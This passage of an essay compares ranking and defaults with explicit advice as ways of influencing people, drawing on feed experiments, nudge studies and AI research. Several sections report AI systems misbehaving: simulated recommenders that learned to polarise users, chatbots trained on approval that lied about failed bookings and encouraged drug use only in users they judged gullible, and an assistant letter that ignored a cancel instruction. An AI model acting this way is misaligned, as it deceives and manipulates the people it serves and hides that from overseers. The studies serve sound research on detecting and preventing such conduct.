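A rule of this kind only works if drivers know about it, so they almost certainly notice it. They also notice the log-off messages and can copy them down, which helps to explain why researchers could quote the exact wording. But a driver can't tell from the message why it mentions $330 and not $300. The queue of trips is the easiest of these to overlook. It contains no claim for her to dispute, and she has to interrupt it while driving.

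A driver can dismiss a pop-up without penalty, but she may lose her job if she ignores the rule. She will probably comply even if she has read it closely and thinks it unfair. This is nearer to coercion than to deference in Raz's sense, because she still weighs the reasons herself, including the threat. She can contest the rule more easily than the queue because she can say exactly what she objects to, but if she contests it by breaking it, she may lose her income while she waits for an answer.

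So the case supports both sides, since shaping is harder for the driver to detect and orders are harder for her to refuse. Uber also relied on prompts to fill shifts it could not officially assign, which shows that a system can use the weaker method to get around limits on the stronger one. Uber's records could show far better than interviews how many drivers stayed on the road because of a prompt and how many because of a penalty.

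### Asking the adviser about the advice

Defenders of explicit direction reasonably reply that people can question, quote and check advice. The fact-checking in the political experiments was possible only because the models' output contained claims to check.

How much this helps depends partly on the kind of mistake. Raz pointed out that a clear mistake need not be a large one. In his example, someone adds up a long column of numbers. If exactly one of them contains a fraction and the total is a whole number, the total is clearly wrong, though perhaps by very little. A total that is out by thousands may look normal until somebody adds the column again. If the assistant misquotes Plan K's annual fee, Dana can catch it in a minute. If it assumes an unrealistic rate of growth over thirty years, the error could cost her far more, and she would probably never find it.

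People also have to check what AI gives them. Rahman and colleagues cite a survey by the personal finance company NerdWallet in which one in five of the Americans who had followed AI financial advice acted on it immediately, without asking a follow-up question. In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) tested whether people stop a document that doesn't do what they asked. In an experiment with 360 participants, some received a letter from an AI assistant that asked for a suspension when their instruction had been to cancel. The difference was visible in the letter, but 75.0% of them sent it. Some may have decided that a suspension was fine, but 11 of those who sent it still said that they wanted to cancel. When the assistant openly resisted the instruction instead, fewer people finished the task, but the letters they sent followed the instruction.

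The reply is therefore strong where the listener, or someone acting for her, can judge the answer and she would lose little by turning it down. It is weak for a patient who can't evaluate a diagnosis, and for a driver who understands an instruction perfectly but would lose too much by refusing it. Shaping is no safer for the patient, though, because someone who can't assess a recommended treatment can't assess a ranked list of treatments either.

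Conversation poses a particular danger because it affects where people take their doubts. If Dana doubts a ranked list, she has to look elsewhere for an answer, perhaps in the brochure or from a colleague, but if she doubts the assistant, the easiest thing is to ask the assistant. A system built to sell Plan K will have a reply ready, and in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, models were more persuasive when they could go back and forth with people. Asking questions protects Dana much better if she asks someone else.

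## How a recommender can learn to change its users

Dana chooses a pension once, but a video app chooses what to show her many times a day and learns from her response each time. If the company trains the app to maximise her engagement over months, the app can succeed by finding what she already likes or by changing what she wants through what it shows her. Such a change is called a *preference shift*, and it can happen without anyone planning it.

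### Ten rounds of A or B

Suppose the app has two kinds of video, A and B, and shows Dana one video per round. She watches A half the time when it is shown. She watches B only 30% of the time at first, but each showing of B raises that rate by ten percentage points, until it reaches 90%. Over ten rounds, always showing A gets the app 5.0 views on average, while always showing B gets it 6.9 (0.3 + 0.4 + 0.5 and so on).

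B gets fewer views at first, ties with the other policy at five rounds (2.5 views each), and gets more over any longer horizon. An app that maximizes only the next view will therefore never show B, while an app trained on ten-round totals will show only B. Its designers asked for engagement and may never have thought about Dana's tastes.

They could add a penalty of 4 for each unit of preference shift. Dana's rate for B goes from 0.3 to 0.9, a shift of 0.6, so the penalty is 2.4. This cuts B's total to 4.5, so A has the higher total again.

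| Rounds | Always A | Always B | Always B, after the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 6.9 | 4.5 |
| 12 | 6.0 | 8.7 | 6.3 |

The penalty stops working at twelve rounds because the app incurs it only once but gains an extra 0.4 of a view every round from a user who now loves B. To work over a long horizon, a penalty has to recur for as long as the shift lasts.

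To recognise the strategy, an investigator would need to see the whole sequence of videos and have some idea of how Dana's tastes would have developed without it. Each screen on its own shows only a video of type B, and the first few look like tests of new content.

Companies do train recommenders for long-term engagement. Pinterest has deployed rewards for retention and deeper sessions on several parts of its service, according to *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026). Another of its rewards is for getting users to use the service beyond their established interests. This may well help people find things they are glad to have found, but it also directly rewards the system when people start coming for something new.

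### A simulated recommender that polarised its users

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, tested whether a standard algorithm would discover such a strategy by itself. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. Their program made 30 recommendations in a row to a simulated user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user, for example, began by clicking on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. Kasirzadeh and Evans also assumed, based on social media research, that seeing articles from the opposing side makes people keener on their own side.

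The program learned to work in three stages. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it identified which side the user was on. In the second quarter, it mostly recommended articles from the opposite side, which the user seldom clicked on. In the second half, it recommended articles from the user's own side, which the user now clicked on more often. It did this with both left-wing and right-wing users, but not with centrists, because it had no way to shift their tastes. Anyone who observed only the second quarter would have seen a left-wing reader getting right-wing articles, and might have taken this for an attempt at balance.

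The polarising strategy earned rewards similar to those of a crude rule that recommended at random for ten rounds and then stuck with whatever had worked best. Yet the program learned the polarising strategy each time Kasirzadeh and Evans retrained it. So a system may learn to change its users even when its owner would lose little by forbidding it. The polarising effect was an assumption built into the simulation, so only experiments on real feeds can measure how real people respond.

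### Estimating the shift before release

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues propose that designers should predict how a new recommender will change its users before they release it. Their method starts with records of what earlier recommenders showed people and what those people chose. A model learns from these records to estimate a user's preferences at each step. Nobody can observe preferences directly, so the researchers assume a rule linking preferences to choices and train the model until its estimates predict the choices users made.

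They can then try out a recommender that no one has used yet. The model estimates Dana's current preferences, the new recommender picks a set of items, and the model simulates her choice. That choice is added to her history, and the cycle repeats. After many cycles, the designers have a forecast of how the recommender would change her preferences.

To decide which changes are acceptable, Carroll and colleagues name two "safe shifts" that they more or less trust and penalise departures from them, without trying to define a good change. One is no change. The other is the change that would occur if the recommender picked items at random, which they treat as an approximation to having no recommender. In training, each item the user picks gets three scores: its value to the user as she is now, to the user as she was at the start, and to the user she would have become under random recommendations.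 A system that has taught Dana to love B scores well on the first but keeps scoring badly on the second in every round, which avoids the problem with the one-off penalty.

All their results come from simulated users over ten steps. A recommender trained for long-run engagement, with no penalty, scored 7.49 for engagement but −0.08 when judged by users' initial preferences. With the penalty, engagement fell to 5.28 and the score by initial preferences rose to 6.21. Engagement therefore fell by about 30%, though Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight. The loss was about 14% when they trained the recommenders on the learned model of users instead of on the simulated users themselves.

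The learned model ranked the recommenders in the right order, but it overrated the worst one. Its three scores for the unpenalised recommender added up to 7.17, when the true total was 3.36. A designer could rely on it to choose between two systems, but probably not to certify that one of them is harmless. The researchers also set up the simulation so that a recommender would benefit from changing its users, and they acknowledge that not all real settings are like this.

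A recommender that planned only one step ahead still drew users towards the same few tastes, though less strongly. In the example of A and B, such an app is harmless only because Dana starts out preferring A and exposure to A doesn't make her like it more.

A model trained on real records could also mistake the system's discovery of an existing interest for a preference shift. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) helps explain why. A system that underestimates someone's interest in a subject rarely shows it to them, so it gets little evidence that it is wrong. If a temporary campaign then puts more of the subject in their feed, the system learns from their response and keeps showing it. If Dana had loved B all along, her record would show her watching more and more of it, much as it would if the app had changed her.

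### Taking away the reward for changing people

Two other remedies leave the outcome alone and change what the system is rewarded for. In *Agent Incentives* (2021), Everitt, Carey and colleagues suggest rewarding a recommender for the clicks a separate model predicts it would have received from the original user, instead of its actual clicks. Dana originally watched B 30% of the time, so ten showings of B score 3.0 however much she has come to like it. Ten showings of A score 5.0, so A remains the better choice over any horizon. The prediction has to leave out the effect of earlier posts, so they suggest training the model on how people respond to each post when they see it by itself.

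But people also change for their own reasons. Kasirzadeh and Evans give the example of a user who becomes interested in politics independently but keeps getting a feed designed for their old interests. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a worse case, in which a therapy chatbot learns Charlie's preferences while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. Even if the chatbot has no incentive to change those preferences, it can have an incentive to preserve them. If it keeps serving them, it will encourage the unhealthy patterns and may keep him from outgrowing them.

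*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) offers a more flexible version. A recommendation can earn a click directly, or it can change the user's preferences and earn clicks later. The method trains the system only on the direct benefit, which it calculates using the preferences the user would have had under some default, such as random recommendations. Rewarding the system according to a frozen model of the user is a special case of this method.

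They illustrate the idea with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is blocking the short path, which is worth 10 points, and the long path is worth 1. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. An agent trained by their method takes the long path. But if the person has fallen in for some other reason, it takes the short path, because it still adapts to changes it didn't cause. It doesn't help the person out of the river, because it hasn't been asked to. Similarly, an app trained this way wouldn't show B to Dana to get her interested in it, but it would start showing her B if a friend had got her interested.

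A recommender can still change its users after the incentive to do so is removed. When Farquhar and colleagues tried the method on a simulated recommender, users' preferences drifted less and the recommendations stayed about as accurate. Some drift remained, and even a recommender that chose at random caused some, because the simulated users grew fonder of whatever they saw. The method makes a system safe only where accidental influence is unlikely to do harm. It also requires someone to decide which parts of a person to protect. Farquhar and colleagues protected users' tastes but let the system build up their loyalty to the platform, which a critic of compulsive app use would probably have wanted to protect too.

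The penalty on shifts has the advantage of covering accidental changes as well as profitable ones. But it depends more heavily on the list of safe shifts, and it is doubtful that the random baseline belongs on that list. A random feed would show B to Dana about half the time, which would raise her rate of watching it from 0.3 to nearly 0.8 over ten rounds. Most of the change that the scheming app caused in her viewing would then count as natural.

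### Welcome and unwelcome shifts

If B stands for conspiracy videos, the app has done something terrible to Dana, but if B stands for mathematics lessons, which are dull at first and get more rewarding, the app has acted like a good teacher, even though the numbers are the same. Carroll and colleagues make this point with a formal example in which changing the story but not the mathematics can make an objectionable influence seem desirable.

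Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, raise this objection against all three remedies. Each remedy considers only whether a system caused a change or gained from causing it, and neither fact shows whether the user wanted to change. They argue that a system can find this out only by learning the user's *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about which preferences to have or how they should change. Someone with a guilty pleasure, for example, likes a film but wishes they didn't. Ashton and Franklin also mention that one of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them. A recommender that gradually won him over to mushrooms would help him, while one penalised for every shift in preferences would leave him disliking them.

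In the example of A and B, the penalty therefore can't be the same for everyone. It should be high if Dana doesn't want to become a keen viewer of B, and zero if she does. Her viewing record doesn't show which is true, so the obvious solution is to ask her. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could warn people before showing them something likely to change them, somewhat as film classifications do, or tell them what it has concluded about their tastes and let them correct it. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), Carroll, Chan and colleagues give the example of Meta asking people how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month and giving the recommender their answers. They note that platforms have a direct conflict of interest over some of these answers. A company that earns money from each hour of viewing would lose money by helping its users watch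 less.

Meta-preferences can shift too. Ashton and Franklin expect them to be more stable than ordinary preferences, since a new burger bar may change what someone wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy. But they accept that a recommender could first change the meta-preference and then satisfy it legitimately, and they don't know how easy that would be. Asking people afterwards whether they approve of a change doesn't solve this. In an example from the 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily. The assistant finds that soothing her worries satisfies her more than nagging her does, and she ends up eating badly but content. She would endorse the result if asked then, though her earlier self would have been horrified.

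That paper compares eight ways of deciding whose preferences a system should serve when they change over time. All eight either encourage influence that people might not want or are so cautious that, in many settings, the system could do nothing. This is discouraging for anyone who wants a formula. The paper points out that it is less discouraging in practice, because people manage to help friends whose wishes change without having a theory of how to do it.

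So the objection shows that the remedies are incomplete, but they still help. An app that has no incentive to change Dana, and that reports unusually large shifts to its designers, is safer than one with neither safeguard. However, the designers can't determine from those reports which shifts she would be grateful for.

### Manipulation that nobody intended

The team that designed Dana's app never meant to change her tastes. Susser and colleagues argue that manipulation requires intention, so perhaps nobody has manipulated her. In a 2023 paper, Carroll and colleagues set out four features that a definition of manipulation by AI might include: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

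The system has an incentive to show B because doing so is the better strategy over any horizon longer than five rounds. But an incentive alone proves little, because a system may never learn to act on it. They therefore define intent without reference to a mind. A system intends an effect if people can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour will serve some objective. This definition separates a systematic pattern from an accident, such as an app showing B a few times while experimenting at random.

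Kasirzadeh and Evans make the idea more precise with a test of whether the same training would have produced different recommendations if recommendations had no effect on preferences. If B had stayed at 0.3 however often Dana saw it, the app would have learned to show A. It shows B because B changes her, which is about as close to intention as this kind of software gets. The test is easy to run in a simulation but very hard on a real platform, where no one can switch off the effect.

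The influence is also covert, because Dana has no way of knowing what the sequence is for. The 2023 paper regards covertness as a likely requirement, for reasons similar to those of Susser and colleagues, and Klenk's example of the father and the New York trip counts against both views. Since Dana's case is covert, this dispute doesn't affect it.

The remaining condition is harm, which depends on what B is and whether she wanted to like it. If B is conspiracy videos, the app meets all four conditions, and it seems right to say it manipulated her. If B is mathematics, the app probably did not harm her, though it still determined her new interest without her consent. On Klenk's own account, on which manipulation is careless influence, the app would be manipulative in both cases, because it would have shown her either one for the same reason.

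Calling this the system's intent doesn't excuse the company. Carroll and colleagues insist that designers remain responsible for the safety of what they build. The company chose the ten-round objective, and once researchers have published the likely consequences, it can't plausibly call them unforeseeable.

### Chatbots trained on approval

A chatbot can learn from its users too, if its maker trains it on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), using small language models that had already had safety training. Other language models simulated the users and supplied the ratings.

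Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. When a flight booking failed, the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded, because users disliked hearing about errors and couldn't see what had happened. When users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, it learned to leave out the drawbacks. The simulated users who went ahead enjoyed themselves and then rated the rest of the conversation more highly. This second behaviour is the nearest parallel to showing B to Dana, since the chatbot gained by changing what the user did next. Williams and colleagues concede that this part of the set-up was unrealistic.

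In another test, only 2% of users would reward a chatbot therapist for encouraging behaviour such as drug use. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from clues in their background and encouraged them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not change, and someone who read a few dozen of its conversations would very likely have found nothing wrong.

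The obvious fixes worked poorly. Mixing in safety examples, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data, improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm. Using a second model to remove bad conversations from the training data stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot then learned to talk people out of booking, for instance by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather. When the researchers let a model write out its reasoning before it answered, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, so a system's stated reasons may not reveal what training has taught it.

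Chatbots trained on approval therefore have a related but different incentive. A feed trained for the long run can get more reward by giving users tastes that raise its reward later, whereas these chatbots mostly got more reward by pleasing people within one or two turns. The researchers also tried training over as many as ten steps, but the training became unstable and the harm didn't noticeably increase. They expect better methods to make long-run influence more effective, but their experiments don't show a chatbot gradually changing a user to get more approval later.

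The users were also simulated, so how far the results apply to real people depends largely on whether they reward answers that are bad for them. The newest evidence suggests that some do. Sharma and colleagues found that potentially disempowering conversations received above-average approval in every subject area. But each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better answer. The ratings also don't show that training on them made any released model worse.

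A company can lower the risk by training on ratings from paid strangers instead of users. The model usually has no information about the person rating it, so it can't learn to pick out gullible raters, but it can still learn what flatters raters in general.

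## How far rankings and defaults move people

To find out how far a ranking moves real people, researchers have to change what some of them see, leave the rest alone and compare the groups afterwards. Simulations can't answer this question, because their programmers assume how fast the simulated users' tastes change. A few teams have now run such experiments on large social media platforms, and economists have studied defaults for over twenty years. Some of these studies detected no effect, while the best-known study of a default found that it changed what more than a third of new employees did.

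### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023 the social media platform X let users choose between two feeds. The "Following" feed showed posts from accounts they followed, newest first. In the "For you" feed, the default, an algorithm reordered those posts, hid some and added others from accounts the user didn't follow. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues used this choice to run an experiment without X's help. They assigned American users at random to one feed or the other, paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks, and surveyed 4,965 of them at the end.

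About three-quarters of these people had been using the algorithmic feed before the study, and the rest had been using the chronological one. The researchers could therefore measure the effect of switching to the algorithmic feed separately from the effect of switching away from it.

People who gained the algorithmic feed moved to the right on several issues. Compared with those who stayed on the chronological feed, they were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and they had a lower opinion of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. But the algorithm had no detectable effect on which party they supported or on *affective polarisation*, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their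 own party and towards the other one. Losing the algorithm had no significant effect on any of these measures.

| At the end of the study | Stayed chronological | Switched to algorithmic | Stayed algorithmic | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared Republican priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Called Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
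| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |

Three of the four groups ended up close together, and only the people who stayed on the chronological feed differed. One would expect this pattern if the algorithm had already influenced most users before the study began and seven weeks without it were too short for the influence to wear off.

The accounts people followed help explain why the effect might last. Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their feeds. The algorithmic feed had more conservative posts than the chronological one (17.1% against 14.6%), more posts from political activists (27.3% against 21.5%) and fewer from news outlets (11.3% against 26.7%). People who switched to the algorithmic feed became more likely to follow conservative activists. By the end, even their chronological feeds, which contain only accounts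 they follow, had about 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. Turning the algorithm off removes its ranking but leaves the follows it prompted, which users made themselves.

The asymmetry might instead reflect differences between the people on each feed, since they had picked their own starting feed. Those on the chronological one were older, better educated and more interested in hard news. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for such differences and the asymmetry remained, but they couldn't adjust for traits they hadn't measured, such as a desire for control. Someone who goes out of their way to avoid an algorithm might also react more strongly to getting one. The effect of switching the algorithm on was also measured in only about 1,200 people, and it seems to be concentrated among Republicans and independents.

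### Why the Meta experiments found no change

The best earlier evidence suggested that feed algorithms had little political effect. It came from *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (2023), for which Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta during the 2020 US election to move consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, and those on Facebook saw fewer uncivil posts. Their political knowledge, polarisation and other key attitudes did not change significantly.

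Two related experiments had similar results. One removed most reshared posts from people's feeds. CITAP's *The 2020 election on Facebook* reports that participants saw much less political news and knew less about current events, but their political attitudes stayed the same. The other showed people less from sources that shared their politics, which didn't change their attitudes either, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*

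These results are mostly compatible with the X study, though they seem to conflict with it. The Meta researchers took the algorithm away from people who already had it, and when Gauthier and colleagues did the same on X, they found no effect either. Unlike the X study, the Meta experiment had no group that gained the algorithm. People who lose the algorithm may keep the opinions they formed while using it, and the Meta participants also kept the friends and pages they had followed while it was on.

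Experiments in which people quit a platform fit this explanation. Gauthier and colleagues cite one from 2018 in which leaving Facebook reduced political polarisation. Leaving cuts people off from the accounts they follow as well as from the ranking.

Alternatively, Facebook's ranking may never have had much influence on opinions. People go to X for politics more than to other platforms, and its algorithm in 2023 favoured one side. The existing experiments can't show whether Facebook's effect persisted or never existed. To find out, researchers would need to give a ranked feed to people with little experience of one.

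The timing of the Meta study causes a further problem. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Facebook made temporary emergency changes to its algorithm after the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. For part of the study, the researchers were therefore comparing the chronological feed with an algorithmic feed that had less misinformation than usual. This mainly affects their findings on misinformation, but it also shows how hard it is to study a ranking that its owner can change at any time.

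### Moving hostile posts up and down

A chronological feed differs from an algorithmic one in many ways, so comparing the two can't show which difference matters. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed one thing at a time in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), which *Science* published in 2025. They used a browser extension to intercept the X feeds of 1,256 Americans in the summer of 2024. A language model scored each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between parties. A post that expressed at least four counted as hostile.

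The experiment lasted ten days, and the extension left the feeds unchanged for the first three. Over the next seven, it moved hostile posts far down the feeds of one group and added hostile posts to the feeds of another. Each group had its own control group, whose feeds did not change.

Afterwards, everyone rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). People who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, and people who had seen more were 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues estimate that Americans' feelings towards the other party have taken about three years to cool by that much. The posts also affected people's moods while they were scrolling, with anger ratings rising or falling by about five points out of 100, but these effects had gone by the final survey.

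Few people noticed the changes. When asked whether the extension had affected their experience of X, 74.2% said they had noticed no impact, and others guessed at changes the researchers hadn't made. The changes made no significant difference to how long people spent on X or how often they liked and reposted things, though a larger study might have found small differences. A company that tracked only usage would probably have missed the effect on users' feelings.

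Chenyan Jia, who co-led the research, said in Northeastern Global News's *New research reveals algorithms' hidden political power*, "We didn't remove anything". The hostile posts stayed in the feed, but people in the first group saw 91% fewer of them than their control group did, because few scrolled far enough to reach the rest. For most of them, moving a post down the feed was almost the same as deleting it. In the second group, the extra posts came from other participants' feeds, since the researchers had no access to all the posts on X. The experiment therefore measures the effect of reading different posts more than the effect of position. Shopping tasks that move a single product up or down a list are a better guide to the effect of position.

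This reranking changed affective polarisation, whereas X's own algorithm, in the study by Gauthier and colleagues, did not. This is probably because Piccardi and colleagues selected posts specifically for content that should make people dislike the other party, while X's algorithm promoted whatever people engaged with, including a lot of entertainment. There may be no general answer to whether ranking polarises people, since the effect depends on what the ranking selects.

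### What a default does after the first year

In the best-known result on defaults, automatic enrolment raised pension participation from 49% to 86%, a much larger effect than any in the feed experiments. *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, which reports that figure, also cites Danish research in which automatic contributions raised saving far more than tax subsidies did. The subsidies produced only one extra cent of saving for each dollar spent.

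People enrol to have more money when they retire, but the effect on their savings is much smaller. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) studied nine American firms that had introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in contributions, or both. They compared about 62,000 employees hired in the year after the change with about 56,000 hired in the year before. Extrapolating from the first year, much as early studies had done, suggested that the policies raised saving by 2.6% of income. When the researchers followed employees for longer and subtracted the money they lost or withdrew, the figure fell to 0.6%. For someone earning $50,000, that is $300 a year instead of $1,300.

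This is partly because many employees hired under the old rules caught up by enrolling or raising their contributions on their own. Many people also left before they had the right to keep all of their employer's contributions. When people changed jobs, they cashed out 42% of the money in their accounts.

Opting out was also more common than earlier research had suggested. One influential study found that about 85% of employees accepted automatic increases when these were the default, but for most plans its data covered only opt-outs made before the first increase was due. When Choi and colleagues measured acceptance on the day increases were due, they found that 43% of employees in 21 plans accepted the first increase and only 29% accepted the third. Acceptance was higher, around 60%, in a larger set of plans run by the investment company Vanguard.

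People also abandon defaults that cost them a lot. In *Automatic enrollment with a 12 percent default contribution rate*, Beshears, Guo and colleagues studied a plan that took 12% of employees' income unless they chose otherwise. A year after joining the firm, only 25% of employees were still at that rate.

This is somewhat reassuring, because it shows that people correct defaults they dislike. But these studies are about whether to save and how much, while Dana's assistant is choosing *which* plan she gets. Someone with no pension may be reminded of it whenever colleagues discuss theirs, and someone who contributes 12% of her income can see the effect on every payslip. If Dana is in Plan K when Plan C would have been better, her payslip won't show it, so she might keep a bad plan for much longer than a contribution rate she couldn't afford. And if the company earns its commission when she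 enrols, it profits from the default's initial effect even if she later withdraws the money.

### The dispute over the average nudge

Most nudges are much weaker than automatic enrolment, and researchers disagree about how weak. In 2022 Mertens and colleagues combined 447 estimates from 212 publications in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies. They reported an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how much people typically differ from one another on the outcome in question, which allows researchers to put calories, savings and electricity on one scale.)

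Averages like this are too high if studies in which a nudge failed are less likely to be published (publication bias). Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, using a method that estimates how many results are missing. The average fell to 0.04. Another team's correction gave −0.01.

The results for different kinds of nudge are more useful for comparing shaping with direction. After correction, the average effect was 0.00 for nudges that provide information, such as labels, and 0.01 for those that offer assistance, such as reminders. For nudges that change the structure of the choice, such as defaults, it was 0.12, with a plausible range of 0 to 0.43, and Maier and colleagues call this evidence undecided. So the correction removed nearly all of the average effect of nudges that mostly tell people things,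 but structural nudges may still have a moderate effect.

Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) argues that both corrections are misleading, because an average near zero can conceal large effects. The corrected models imply that true effects vary widely between nudges. If those effects are spread evenly around zero, nearly half of all nudges push people the wrong way. To explain why 91% of the estimates in the data are positive, the models assume that researchers found many negative effects and never published them. But the data would look much the same if most nudges did very little, a few did a lot, and hardly any backfired.

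When Replication Index analysed only the positive results, it estimated an average effect of 0.37, with a wide margin of error. It also predicted that about 72% of the statistically significant results would be significant again if someone repeated the studies exactly. This is good evidence that some nudges work, but a much weaker guide to what to expect from a new nudge, since nobody knows in advance whether it will succeed. Maier and colleagues had already accepted that some nudges might be effective, so the two sides disagree less than their titles suggest.

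The largest effect in the data shows how mixed the studies are. It comes from a cafeteria where customers ate more on days when portions were bigger. The reported effect was 3.08 standard deviations, but it was inflated. Many customers finished everything on the plate, so the amounts they ate hardly varied, and the effect was divided by this small variation. Measured by the calories in the whole meal, the effect was about 0.8. It is also doubtful whether giving people more food counts as a nudge.

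Similar doubts have arisen about environmental policy. After correcting for missing studies, Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026) reached the conclusion stated in their title, *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*.

### Trials with nothing left in the drawer

Researchers can avoid guessing at missing studies if someone has kept a record of every trial. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) used such records from two of the largest "nudge units" in the United States, teams that test behavioural interventions for government agencies. They compared 126 of these units' randomised trials, covering 23 million people, with trials published in academic journals. The average nudge raised the share of people who did what the designers wanted by 8.7 percentage points in the journal trials and by 1.4 points in the government trials.

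DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap between the academic and government results to selective publication, which small samples made worse. A typical group receiving a nudge had 484 people in the academic trials and about 10,000 in the government ones (DellaVigna and Linos 2020, working paper). Trials as small as the academic ones can reliably detect only large effects, so when they produce a significant result, the estimate is often too high. Most of the remaining gap comes from differences between the nudges. For example, academics more often dealt with people in person, while governments mostly sent letters and emails.

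The 1.4-point figure reflects the effect of brief, impersonal direction more than the effect of shaping choice environments. The researchers left out the one government trial that changed a default, and legal and practical constraints had largely prevented the units from trying others. Most of the remaining trials used statements addressed to people, such as simplified letters, reminders and comparisons with others. In one, a city sent residents a postcard encouraging them to repair their homes. Nobody has a comparable record of every default that governments or companies have tried.

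Technology companies test product changes on very large numbers of users and could keep records of this kind. But they have less reason than a government agency to publish failures, or successes that users might resent.

### Small averages, long exposure and other people

An average shift doesn't show how many people moved. If a group feels two degrees warmer on average towards the other party, everyone may have moved by two degrees, or one person in ten may have moved by twenty. The difference matters if, as Enoch thinks, an influence is worse the more it explains what a person does. The ranking explains very little of how anyone feels if everyone moved by two degrees, but it may explain a great deal of how a few people feel if only they moved.

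A company or political campaign may care only about the total effect across many people, which is why Benn and Lazar worried about stochastic manipulation. The feed experiments show that small shifts across a large group are realistic, though none of them measured votes.

Extrapolating over time is riskier. Piccardi and colleagues changed people's feeds for a week and took their final measurements the next day. Gauthier and colleagues ran their trial for seven weeks, and the Meta researchers ran theirs for three months. The pension research suggests that a large initial effect can shrink as people opt out or catch up, whereas the follows on X suggest that an early influence can outlast its cause. A short trial could therefore greatly overstate or understate what a feed does to someone over ten years. Repeated exposure would also allow a recommender to gain from changing its users, as in the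 simulations by Kasirzadeh and Evans. None of these trials tested whether a real recommender had learned to do that.

Trials also miss effects on people who aren't in them. Choi and colleagues cite a study of one such possible effect, which found that the spouses of automatically enrolled employees did not cut their own retirement contributions in response. On a social network, such effects are harder to trace and probably more important. When Piccardi and colleagues moved hostile posts lower in a few hundred feeds, the people writing those posts had no reason to notice. If X did the same for everyone, hostile posts would get less attention, and some politicians and activists might change how they write. The trial couldn't measure that change, which might be larger than the direct effect.

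Spillovers can also hide an existing effect. Someone on a chronological feed still reads posts by people whose views the algorithm may have influenced, and talks to such people at work. This makes the two groups in a trial more alike than they would be if one lived in a world without the algorithm. To measure the full difference, researchers would have to switch whole communities from one feed to another and follow them for years, which they could hardly do without the platform's cooperation.

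## Experiments that test both modes side by side

The feed experiments changed rankings, and the persuasion experiments changed what a chatbot wrote. To find out which mode influences people more, researchers have to randomly assign similar people to one or the other and measure the same choice. Very few have done this. Three Princeton researchers made the most direct comparison, using eBooks.

### Selling books by position and by argument

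In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 Americans who regularly read eBooks each chose one book from a catalogue of 5,495 real titles. The software secretly picked a random fifth of the books each person saw to be sponsored. The sponsored books therefore suited people no better than the others, and someone unaffected by the promotion would choose one about 20% of the time.

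Some participants used an ordinary search engine, which showed ten books to a page and put the two sponsored ones at the top. The others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading AI models. It showed its suggestions in a carousel that people swipe through, and always put sponsored books first. One version of the chatbot described every book neutrally. The researchers told another version to persuade people to take a sponsored book, and left the method to the model. A third version did the same, but with a warning beforehand and "Sponsored" labels on the books. The researchers told the last version to persuade people without letting them notice.

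| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
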